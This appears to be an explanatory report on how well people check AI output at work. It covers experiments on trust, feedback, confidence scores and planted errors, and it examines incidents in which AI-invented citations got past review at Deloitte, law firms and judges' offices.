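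This conclusion rests mainly on one of ten interviews, in which an employee said of colleagues that "people innately trust things internally". In a survey of 25 employees, 13 said they never or rarely clicked on the sources below an AI answer, but the researchers note that some may not have needed to. The same 25 people gave the AI tool an average trust score of 3.92 out of 5 and the company's older search system 3.72. Both were company systems, so the comparison can't show how much trust the company's approval added. A better test would be to show employees the same answers under the company's name and under an outside chatbot's name.

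Employees at the company generally built trust in the AI by comparing its answers with other sources and asking colleagues or the HR department. One employee said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer."

It is reasonable to worry that employees will take a company's approval of an AI tool to mean that somebody has checked its answers. At one company, the tool's answers depended on the company's own HR articles, and some problems that employees blamed on the AI came from articles that were out of date or badly organised.

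The company told users that they were responsible for how they used the answers. The person in charge of the tool summed up the message as "You can use AI, but the risk is on you", and wondered how to get anyone to use it on those terms. Making users responsible may therefore lead some to avoid a useful tool instead of checking its answers.

### Which explanation fits best

People may leave an AI's error alone because they presume the AI is competent, because they think the error is someone else's responsibility, or because objecting takes effort or is awkward. The effort of making a correction can't explain the difference between the two groups of teachers, because both groups only had to enter a number. It might explain some of the error that remained uncorrected under both labels.

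Awkwardness doesn't explain the difference either. Contradicting a colleague should be more uncomfortable than contradicting software, so teachers trying to avoid discomfort would have changed the AI's grade more readily. When the grade was harsh, they changed the AI's less readily. However, the colleague was imaginary, and none of these studies tested how people behave when objecting means challenging a tool their boss has promoted.

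We can't separate presumed competence from shifted responsibility in the teacher experiment, because the two ratings overlap and teachers gave both after grading. The managers' behaviour is more informative. If they had presumed that ALEX-3 was competent, they should have signed off its work with more confidence and asked for fewer extra reviews. Their confidence didn't rise, and at the organisations where the label mattered they asked for more reviews. This favours shifted responsibility, at least for those managers. The experiments by Le and Kunz are consistent with shifted responsibility, but all the output in them was labelled as AI output, so we can't tell from them whether people would check a colleague's work any better.

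To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could give reviewers a mix of right and wrong outputs, and randomly vary the AI's stated track record and who is accountable for its mistakes. They could also ask reviewers whether each output is wrong before asking what they want to do with it, to identify those who recognise an error but leave it in place.

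## Feedback, confidence scores and planted errors

Most participants in the experiments described so far never found out whether they had judged the AI's output correctly. Feedback might help, because a reviewer who learns that a rejected output was right has a reason to decide differently next time. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied how people's use of an AI adviser changes with experience. In two main studies and four supplementary ones, participants rated companies' creditworthiness over three sessions, with advice from an AI system that was more accurate than they were.

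### Credit ratings over three sessions

An earlier conference paper, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), describes two experiments of this kind with 257 students at South Korean business schools. Participants rated 10 companies in each of three sessions over about two months. For each company they saw 18 facts, such as its total assets and annual sales, and chose a rating from 1 (the highest) to 20. They then saw the AI's rating, which was typically off by about 2.5 categories, and could change their own. In one of the experiments they also saw the company's rating from the year before. After each session they saw how well they had done overall, but not which ratings had been wrong.

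*The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary of the six studies from the Journal of Management Studies, reports that participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's with experience and that accuracy rose steadily from session to session. Participants who moved further towards the AI's rating were more accurate, as one would expect with a better adviser. But most still gave their own first estimate a lot of weight. When the AI's rating was far from theirs, they were more likely to change their estimate but moved a smaller fraction of the way towards the AI's. Someone who had chosen 8 might move to 9 if the AI's rating was 10, but only to 10 if it was 16. In the 2022 experiments, participants accepted the advice for only about a third of the companies.

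Last year's rating kept participants' first estimates further from the AI's, but it also made them more willing to follow the advice when the two figures were close together.

The timing of the improvement suggests that feedback helped. Participants received feedback only between sessions, and the estimates in the 2022 paper imply that accuracy rose by about one rating category from the first session to the second, assuming that the statistical model treats the first session as the baseline. Within a session, accuracy didn't improve from one company to the next, and may have fallen slightly. However, every group received feedback, so the experiments can't show how much accuracy would have improved with practice alone.

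Participants learned to give more weight to an AI adviser that deserved it, which improves calibration. But the results don't show that they got better at spotting the companies on which the AI was badly wrong, which is what an organisation needs if it relies on reviewers to catch errors. They may even have got worse at it, because a reviewer whose first impressions have come to resemble the AI's no longer has an independent estimate to compare with its advice.

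The researchers recommend dashboards that compare an employee's predictions with the AI's and with what happened. This feedback would be more detailed than in the 2022 experiments, which gave participants only session totals. The dashboards also require somebody to find out the right answer. A logistics firm learns when each parcel arrived, but an insurer learns that a claim summary was wrong only if somebody checks it or a customer complains.

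### What a confidence score should mean

An organisation can also help reviewers before they decide, by showing how confident the AI is in each output. Suppose that three tools produce the same 1,000 claim summaries, of which 870 are right, but give them different confidence scores:

| Summaries | Right | Share right | Tool A's score | Tool B's score | Tool C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 570 | 95% | 95% | 99% | 87% |
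| 300 | 240 | 80% | 80% | 95% | 87% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 90% | 87% |

Tool A is well calibrated, because each score matches the share of summaries that are right. Tool B is overconfident. Its scores imply about 31 errors, but 130 summaries are wrong. Its scores still rank the three groups in the right order, so a handler who checks the 400 lowest-scoring summaries reviews 100 of the 130 errors with either tool.

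Tool C is also well calibrated, since 87% of the summaries it scores at 87% are right. But it gives every summary the same score, so the scores don't help a handler choose which ones to check. A random sample of 400 would include about 52 errors. So even if a supplier says its tool is well calibrated, the buyer still needs to know whether the scores are lower when the tool is wrong.

### Scores that mislead

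The doctors who saw an accuracy rating beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations did better than those who didn't, but an inaccurate rating could have made them do worse. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effect of misleading confidence scores. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their own.

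The researchers scripted the AI's answers and made half of them right. The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, where it showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five answers were labelled medium confidence.

With helpful labels, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), compared with 2 points (0 to 4) with misleading labels. On the researchers' odds-based measures, the tendency to follow wrong advice was about three times as strong with misleading labels as with helpful ones, and the tendency to reject right advice was about twelve times as strong. Showing low confidence in right answers also does harm, although discussions of AI confidence tend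 to concentrate on overconfidence.

Fregosi and colleagues describe the helpful labels as well calibrated and the misleading ones as miscalibrated. The two kinds of label also differed in discrimination, since the helpful ones separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the session, the labels misled participants almost as often as they helped, so participants would have lost little by ignoring them. Participants still followed the labels, perhaps because nobody had told them how reliable the labels were.

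Each puzzle always came with the same answer and label, so some of the 18-point difference may be due to differences between the puzzles. The scripted AI was also an extreme case, since few real tools would express such high confidence in so many wrong answers.

Participants rated the AI's advice as more useful when the label showed high rather than low confidence (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale). Ratings differed much less between helpful and misleading labels (2.21 compared with 2.09). Suppliers who want satisfied users therefore have a reason to make their tools display high confidence.

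Explanations can have a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. An employer who asks for detailed explanations so that staff can check the AI's work may only increase their trust in it.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

Even a good confidence score helps only if people give it the right weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) studied how people combine an AI's predictions with their own research. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false. For each statement, they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and could follow a link to a Google search. They then entered their own estimate and learned the right answer.

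When the AI was confident about a statement, participants were right less often than they would have been if they had followed it. They also put less effort into these statements, which the researchers measured by time spent, clicks on the search link and reported use of an outside source.

Agarwal and colleagues find that participants relied on the AI enough to do less research, yet did not follow it enough. They responded to its prediction about as much as they should have, but gave too much weight to what they knew or had found themselves. Doing less research made their own information only slightly less accurate. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining that information badly with the AI's prediction, even though they received feedback after every statement.

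The radiologists mentioned earlier also gave AI predictions too little weight, but that study's explanation was that they had too little confidence in the AI. The difference matters for training because evidence of the AI's accuracy should help staff who doubt the AI, while staff who overrate themselves may need evidence of how accurate they are.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, studied how well people judge their own ability. They asked 732 participants how likely it was that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. The researchers measured how well calibrated participants were by comparing each person's average confidence without AI with how often that person was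 right.

The AI helped less able people more. Among people of the same ability, those who judged themselves accurately benefited more from it. A one standard deviation increase in this calibration went with a 20% larger benefit. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. But less able people also tended to judge themselves less accurately, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that correcting this would nearly double how much AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers.

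Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI but not self-knowledge, so people who judge their own ability accurately may also differ in other ways that help them use AI. Still, the result suggests a cheap experiment for employers. An insurer could have claims handlers summarise 20 files without AI and guess how many they got right, then tell them the actual number.

### Which cases to automate

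If people make the results worse when the AI is confident, an organisation could stop asking them about those cases. To identify these cases, Agarwal and colleagues compare the accuracy of the AI alone with that of people who have seen its prediction. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see such predictions are right 90% of the time. An automated decision would be right 95% of the time, so people shouldn't be involved. If the AI gives another statement a 60% chance and people who see that figure are right 75% of the time, people should decide.

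Someone who combined the evidence correctly would do at least as well as the AI alone, because they could always follow it. The case for automation in this experiment therefore depends on how people actually behave.

The researchers estimated these accuracy rates in a first round of the experiment, used them to forecast the results of five ways of dividing the work, and tested the forecasts in a second round. All five forecasts were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI's confidence was high and gave people the rest along with the AI's predictions. Withholding those predictions made no detectable difference, since they added little information when the AI's confidence was low.

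In organisations that need a person to make every decision, showing people the AI's prediction worked significantly better than giving them no help. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, but a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. They estimate that this arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than automating everything.

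These results come from true-or-false questions on which every mistake counts the same, but an insurer may care much more about wrongly refusing a claim than about wrongly paying one. The method also needs calibrated scores. If the insurer automated every summary with a score of at least 90%, it would send out 600 unreviewed summaries containing 30 errors with tool A in the table above, and all 1,000 summaries, containing 130 errors, with tool B. The insurer could correct tool B's scores by checking a sample of summaries and replacing each score with the share of sampled summaries with that score that were right.

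Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets the time to look up one figure in a draft at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so a full check of a nine-line draft saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. With the same times, the insurer would gain slightly from checking even tool A's most confident summaries, because a 5% chance of losing 600 minutes is an average loss of 30 minutes. But if the handler recognises only 70% of the errors, the check saves an average of 21 minutes, less than the 27 it takes, so the insurer should skip it.

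An organisation that stops reviewing some cases also stops learning about errors in them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related problem in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, with AI flagging payments that look wrong so that people can correct them. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 would reach it by also carrying out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. If it flagged every detectable error, the numbers would be 21 and 27. Ordinary review therefore helps more when the AI detects less than expected.

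### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest measure of how well people review AI output is the override rate, because software can record it automatically. But a low rate may mean that the tool is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. In each row of this table, reviewers override 50 of 1,000 outputs:

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Catch rate | Share of right outputs accepted |
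|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewer | 40 | 36 | 14 | 90% | 98.5% |
| Good tool, reviewer who overrides at random | 40 | 2 | 48 | 5% | 95% |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 98.8% |

The relationship between these figures is

override rate = E × C + (1 − E) × (1 − R)

where E is the share of outputs that are wrong, C is the catch rate, and R is the share of right outputs that reviewers accept. A manager who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns.

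Managers therefore need to measure C and R separately. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a paper on AI in legal work, uses both rates to measure appropriate reliance. Both are needed because a reviewer can get a perfect score on one by accepting everything, or on the other by rejecting everything.

Some real correction rates are just as ambiguous as those in the table. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use AI to write up their consultations. Of these, 41% said they correct nearly all of the notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. A GP who corrects nearly every note may have a poor tool or may just dislike its style, while one who corrects few may have a good tool or may not be reading the notes closely.

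In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). A manager who counted only revisions would have had almost no sign that the experts could spot errors.

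Recording approvals doesn't solve the problem either. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool for reviewing research literature that makes users approve each main stage before it continues. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 participants rated how much they trusted its summaries without further checking, and 35% chose 4 or 5 out of 5. This doesn't show how many of them skipped the checks, but people with that much trust could easily approve a stage without reading it.

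To estimate the two rates, an organisation can have an expert re-check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted and another of those they overrode. It can also count errors found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated research work, what defects were found afterwards, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Such records cost less than re-checking, but they leave out errors that nobody finds.

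### Planting known errors

Airports face an extreme version of this problem. Almost no bags contain a bomb, so an airport can't learn from real bombs whether its screeners would notice one. Software therefore inserts images of weapons and explosives into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener responds. The screener then learns that the threat was a test.

An insurer could do the same by changing the accident date in a correct summary and adding that summary to a handler's queue. If its tool gets 1% of summaries wrong, the insurer would have to re-check about 5,000 summaries to find 50 real errors. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,250 hours. It could instead plant 50 errors. If handlers caught 35 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

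The insurer could also use this figure to estimate how many real errors handlers missed. If they caught 14 over the same period, there were probably about 20 in total (14/0.7), and about six reached customers. This estimate works only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested primary care doctors with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the drafts with errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

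The doctors caught some omissions, which is mildly encouraging. Williams argues that a reviewer can check a false statement against a source, but can find an omission only by redoing the work. This claim is more plausible for a long legal brief than for a short message, where it may be too strong because a doctor can see what the patient asked and notice that the reply doesn't answer it.

Planted errors can also test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were errors of omission. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some systems may have done well partly by flagging a lot.

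In *Counting the Bandages*, researchers planted wrong figures in AI-written drafts and had an AI reviewer look for them. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when limited to one lookup per draft, and all of them with nine lookups. In one experiment, it corrected the figure all 20 times that it looked up a line that exposed the error. Its misses therefore came from not checking the right line, so more lookups would help this reviewer more than better training in recognising errors.

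### When errors are rare

Planted errors may also change how people review by making errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of those cells on average, although they knew how rare the cells were. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

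Careful people can do this too, because anyone trying to minimise mistakes should demand stronger evidence of cancer when cancer is rare. But a missed cancer usually matters more than a false alarm, and the same may be true of an undetected error in a medical note.

Reviewers become more likely to face this problem as AI tools improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a set of clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained invented material and 3.45% left something out. At those rates, about 147 of 10,000 summaries would contain inventions and 345 would have omissions, but a doctor who read 20 might well see no inventions.

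Adding reviewers doesn't always help. When each person misses more than half of the targets, a majority vote misses even more, as Epping and colleagues found with groups of seven students at the 10% rate. In that situation, an organisation with several reviewers would do better to recheck any output that even one of them doubts.

Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Of the other two thirds, 20% showed cancerous cells for all participants. Of the images with known answers, 20% showed cancerous cells for some participants and 50% for others.

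When 20% of the cells were cancerous in both the images with known answers and the other images, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the noncancerous ones. Those who saw more cancerous cells among the images with known answers missed fewer in the other images but raised more false alarms. Frequent test items can therefore make people more alert to real targets, at least in this task. None of these participants was reviewing AI output, but a reviewer looking for an occasional error among mostly good summaries has a similar job.

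### Costs and side effects

The extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and that frequent planted errors raise the catch rate from 60% to 80% but also raise the share of correct summaries that handlers reject from 2% to 10%. The handlers would then catch 4 more errors but reject about 78 more correct summaries. That may be acceptable for cancer diagnoses but would be a bad exchange for most office work. An insurer that only wants to measure the catch rate can plant fewer errors, which should disturb handlers' judgement less.

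Handlers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. If the insurer always changes the accident date, handlers will check dates and pay less attention to the rest of the summary. The measured catch rate will then rise even though they catch no more real errors. It is better to plant errors that the tool has made before, including omissions, although this leaves out any kind of error that nobody has noticed yet. Litvak likewise warns that it is unclear how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

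Test images of bombs are harmless, but other planted errors, such as a wrong dose in a reply to a patient, can do harm if they leave the organisation. The software has to track every planted error and stop or correct the output before it is sent, whatever the reviewer decides. It also has to keep planted errors out of any records that staff or other AI tools might use later.

Staff may resent secret tests, especially if managers use the results to rank them. Such rankings would often be unfair, because a handler who catches 80% of errors in the long run would still catch three or fewer out of five planted errors about a quarter of the time. Managers would do better to tell staff that tests will happen, use the results to judge the whole team, and show each handler the errors they missed soon afterwards. The insurer can also check whether handlers who corrected a planted error reported it,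 which it can't learn from the catch rate.

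## Invented citations that passed professional review

Invented citations are among the easiest AI errors to check for, because even a reviewer who doesn't know the subject can usually look them up in a library catalogue or legal database within minutes. Yet they have got past reviewers at a large consultancy, at law firms and in the offices of two American federal judges. These incidents don't show how often reviewers catch such errors, because nobody planted the errors or counted how many others the reviewers caught. But the letters and court rulings that followed record who used AI, who knew about it and who was supposed to check.

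### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on welfare who don't meet conditions such as looking for work. Part of the job was to compare the system's code with the law. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

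Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) has since released. The consultants had given the client a proposal that set out the tools, risks and safeguards. The client agreed to one use, a ChatGPT-based tool that ran on the client's systems and helped to analyse the code. At the end of the project, however, the consultants also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, to prepare the text for publication. They had the AI shorten a summary of a court case, and complete and format a source list and draft citations according to a style guide.

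Completing a citation means supplying facts, such as a title, year or page range, and a language model can supply plausible ones whether or not they are true. Nobody asked the client about either task, perhaps because both sound clerical.

Deloitte wrote that everyone on the consulting team had received training on the limits of AI and the importance of checking all output against source materials. It said a review had corrected some errors but missed others, without naming the reviewer or describing the check. In an apology to the client on 14 October, however, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

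The later account is more convincing, because a reviewer who compared every reference with its source would have noticed that some of the sources did not exist. The September letter also mentions a review of the output from MyAssist and from the code tool, but not of the ChatGPT output used in the published text. The omission may just be loose wording.

Officials at the department had looked at the references too. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that one official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine of them broken links, three days before the date of the final report. But none of the references that a journalist later questioned had a link, so testing the links would have missed them even if they were already in the draft.

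### A book outside the author's field

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the Deloitte report in early August. It credited a book about welfare administration to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. Rudge told AP (2025) that he knew at once that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of it and the title sounded preposterous. Graell (2025) reports in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government over a report* that he then knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether they had written the titles credited to them. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the Australian Financial Review.

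The invented book was called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*. Most readers would probably have found that title plausible, as Crawford really had written *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. Rudge was suspicious because he knew the field and the people in it. Confirming the error then took no expertise, since he could ask the supposed author.

This kind of knowledge covers only a small area. Officials who later checked the footnotes couldn't find a cited paper on planning software releases, and a welfare lawyer would have had little reason to doubt it. Deloitte could have had someone look up every reference instead of relying on a suspicious reader. At five minutes each, the report's 141 footnotes would have taken about 12 hours to check, a small expense on a contract of this size.

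Even a check of every footnote can miss errors. The officials marked more than 40 references in the final report for review, some because they couldn't find the source and others for slips such as a misspelt name. The report cited one document by Australia's ombudsman five times, each time as "Report No 3" when it was No 2. The officials flagged the error in three footnotes and marked the citation as accurate in the other two. Five footnotes are too few to estimate a catch rate, but the officials missed the error twice even though they knew the report contained false citations and were looking for them.

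### What Deloitte told its client

The department forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte on 22 August. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Its planned press statement described them as a few titles that "did not fully match the corresponding sources".

Five days later, the journalist asked about the body of the report, which discussed *Amato*, a 2019 court case about robo-debt. That scheme had used automated calculations to claim money back from people on welfare. The report misspelt the judge's name and quoted from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. The consultants had asked AI to shorten the summary of this case.

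In its letter of 2 September to the finance department, Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI on the citations and the case summary. It also claimed that it had already told the employment department what had caused the errors. Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte withdrew the claim four days later, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

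Rishniw also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, because of the errors and because Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment.

The delay made it harder for officials to know what to check. If they believed Deloitte had copied some titles wrongly, they would check the titles. If they had known from the start that AI had condensed a court case, they could have compared the summary with the court's order and found the invented quotation themselves, instead of learning about it from a journalist.

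Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, after a review that it said involved no AI. It had amended the citations, the summary of *Amato* and some of the wording. It had also added a disclosure about AI, but this covered only the code analysis, which the client had approved. The disclosure did not mention that Deloitte had also used AI on the citations, where the errors were.

### Whether the findings stood

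Deloitte wrote in the corrected report that the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The department likewise said the substance was intact and the recommendations unchanged.

Rudge disagreed, arguing in PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* that nobody can trust recommendations based on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". But in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

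Deloitte's first list of corrections partly supports the critics. The report had cited a non-existent book attributed to Crawford six times, for pages between 45 and 125. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter from a book on automated government, which Crawford had written with two other academics, and gave no page numbers. It replaced an invented article on social security with a real one by the same author about the office of Australia's information commissioner. If the consultants had started with a real source and AI had garbled the title, the replacement should have been about the same subject. Rudge noticed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on any particular evidence.

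The recommendations may still be right, because the review also relied on the system's code, internal documents and interviews. But the department had hired Deloitte to check independently whether its system worked as intended, and an invented quotation from a judge gives the department less reason to rely on the legal part of the review.

Some lawyers have corrected court filings in much the same way. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which opponents complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer, who had used AI to revise the brief, removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that went with them. The court called this a cover-up, according to the legal data company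 Vaquill (2026).

### Lawyers who knew the risk

Lawyers have had plenty of warning about invented citations. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two of them for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison admits that he naively expected the publicity to stop other professionals from making the same mistake. By 2026, one American judge was writing that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse" (quoted in AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

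In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama in July 2025, the law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. The firm had warned its lawyers about invented citations and required them to get approval before using AI for legal research. One of its partners knew the policy, but while reviewing a colleague's draft, he used ChatGPT to find citations for points of law he considered well settled and added them without looking them up. The colleague filed the document without checking the additions, and the partner in charge of the case didn't check them either. The prisoner's lawyers discovered that the cases didn't exist.

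The English High Court's *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025 dealt with lawyers from two cases. In the first, a housing case against a London council, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI to draft the document, but accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in web search results without realising what they were. The court rejected her explanation and concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and denied it. In the second, a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

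Search results may also explain a more recent incident, in which a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. A firm's rule about chatbots may not help if its lawyers don't think of a search engine as AI.

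Judges' staff have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors such as false quotations. The judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both judges' offices issued the rulings before completing their usual reviews.

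In April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a court filing with invented citations and other errors. The firm said its lawyers had to complete training before using AI tools and that its policy required them to verify the output. The lawyers on this case hadn't followed the policy. The firm's separate process for reviewing court filings also missed the errors, which another law firm in the case found.

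| Case | Who used AI | What happened next | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte report | Consultants preparing the text for publication | A review caught only some of the errors | Checking, and telling the client that AI was used |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | A partner reviewing a draft | Two colleagues relied on his additions | Checking by the partner, then assigning someone to check his additions |
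| *Ayinde*, housing case | Probably the barrister | The barrister relied on the citations | Checking |
| *Ayinde*, bank case | The client | The solicitor relied on the client's research | Assigning the check to a lawyer |
| Judge Neals | An intern | The ruling went out before the usual review | Knowing that AI was used, and checking |
| Judge Wingate | A law clerk | The order went out before the usual review | Checking |
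| Sullivan & Cromwell | Lawyers preparing a court filing | A second review missed the errors | Checking, twice |

At two of these organisations, the errors entered late in the work. Deloitte's consultants used AI on the citations at the end of the project, and the Butler Snow partner added his citations while reviewing someone else's draft. A rule that a second person must review every draft does little good if somebody can add to the draft afterwards or if the reviewer adds the errors. A firm can deal with this by checking citations last and repeating the check whenever anyone changes them.

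The Sullivan & Cromwell case is harder to explain because the firm did have a second review. A reviewer who reads for argument and style may never look up the cited cases, so it matters whether anyone was specifically assigned to open each one.

### What 2,184 cases can and can't show

A lawyer who finds an invented citation before filing leaves no court record, so these cases include only citations that lawyers failed to catch. The same limit applies to the best-known list of such cases, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. According to Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. NPR (2025) had reported 206 in July 2025. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October 2026.

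Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who have no colleagues to check their work. Vaquill counted 587 that involved lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October, plus one without a date. This rise could mean that lawyers are checking less carefully, that more of them use AI, or that opponents and judges have learned to look up suspicious citations.

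Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. To calculate an error rate from the count, researchers would need to know how many filings involved AI. A catch rate would also require the number of errors lawyers found before filing and the number nobody ever found.

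A list of filings with invented citations doesn't show how many others lawyers caught before filing, so it can't establish their catch rate. Suppose that lawyers let 400 such filings through in a year. Their catch rate would be 99% if they had caught 40,000 others, but 9% if they had caught 40. A firm can estimate its own catch rate by planting false citations in drafts.

Courts are also unusually good at exposing invented citations, because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look them up, and a consultant's report has no opposing lawyers. Fortune (2025) describes a 526-page Deloitte report on healthcare that a Canadian province released in May 2025. The report cited made-up academic papers, which a news outlet exposed only in November. Invented sources in reports that attract less attention may well go unnoticed.

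### Fines and other reasons to check

Judges usually respond to invented citations by penalising the lawyer, which should give other lawyers a reason to check. The fines are often modest. Vaquill found a monetary penalty recorded in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, counting orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to check. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the two and a half hours of checking cost $750. A lawyer who cared only about a $3,000 fine would check only if the chance of being fined for not checking were above 25%. The true chance is probably much lower, since many unchecked briefs contain no invented citations. Huang and colleagues model this problem, in which a worker who loses too little from an error has no reason to look for it.

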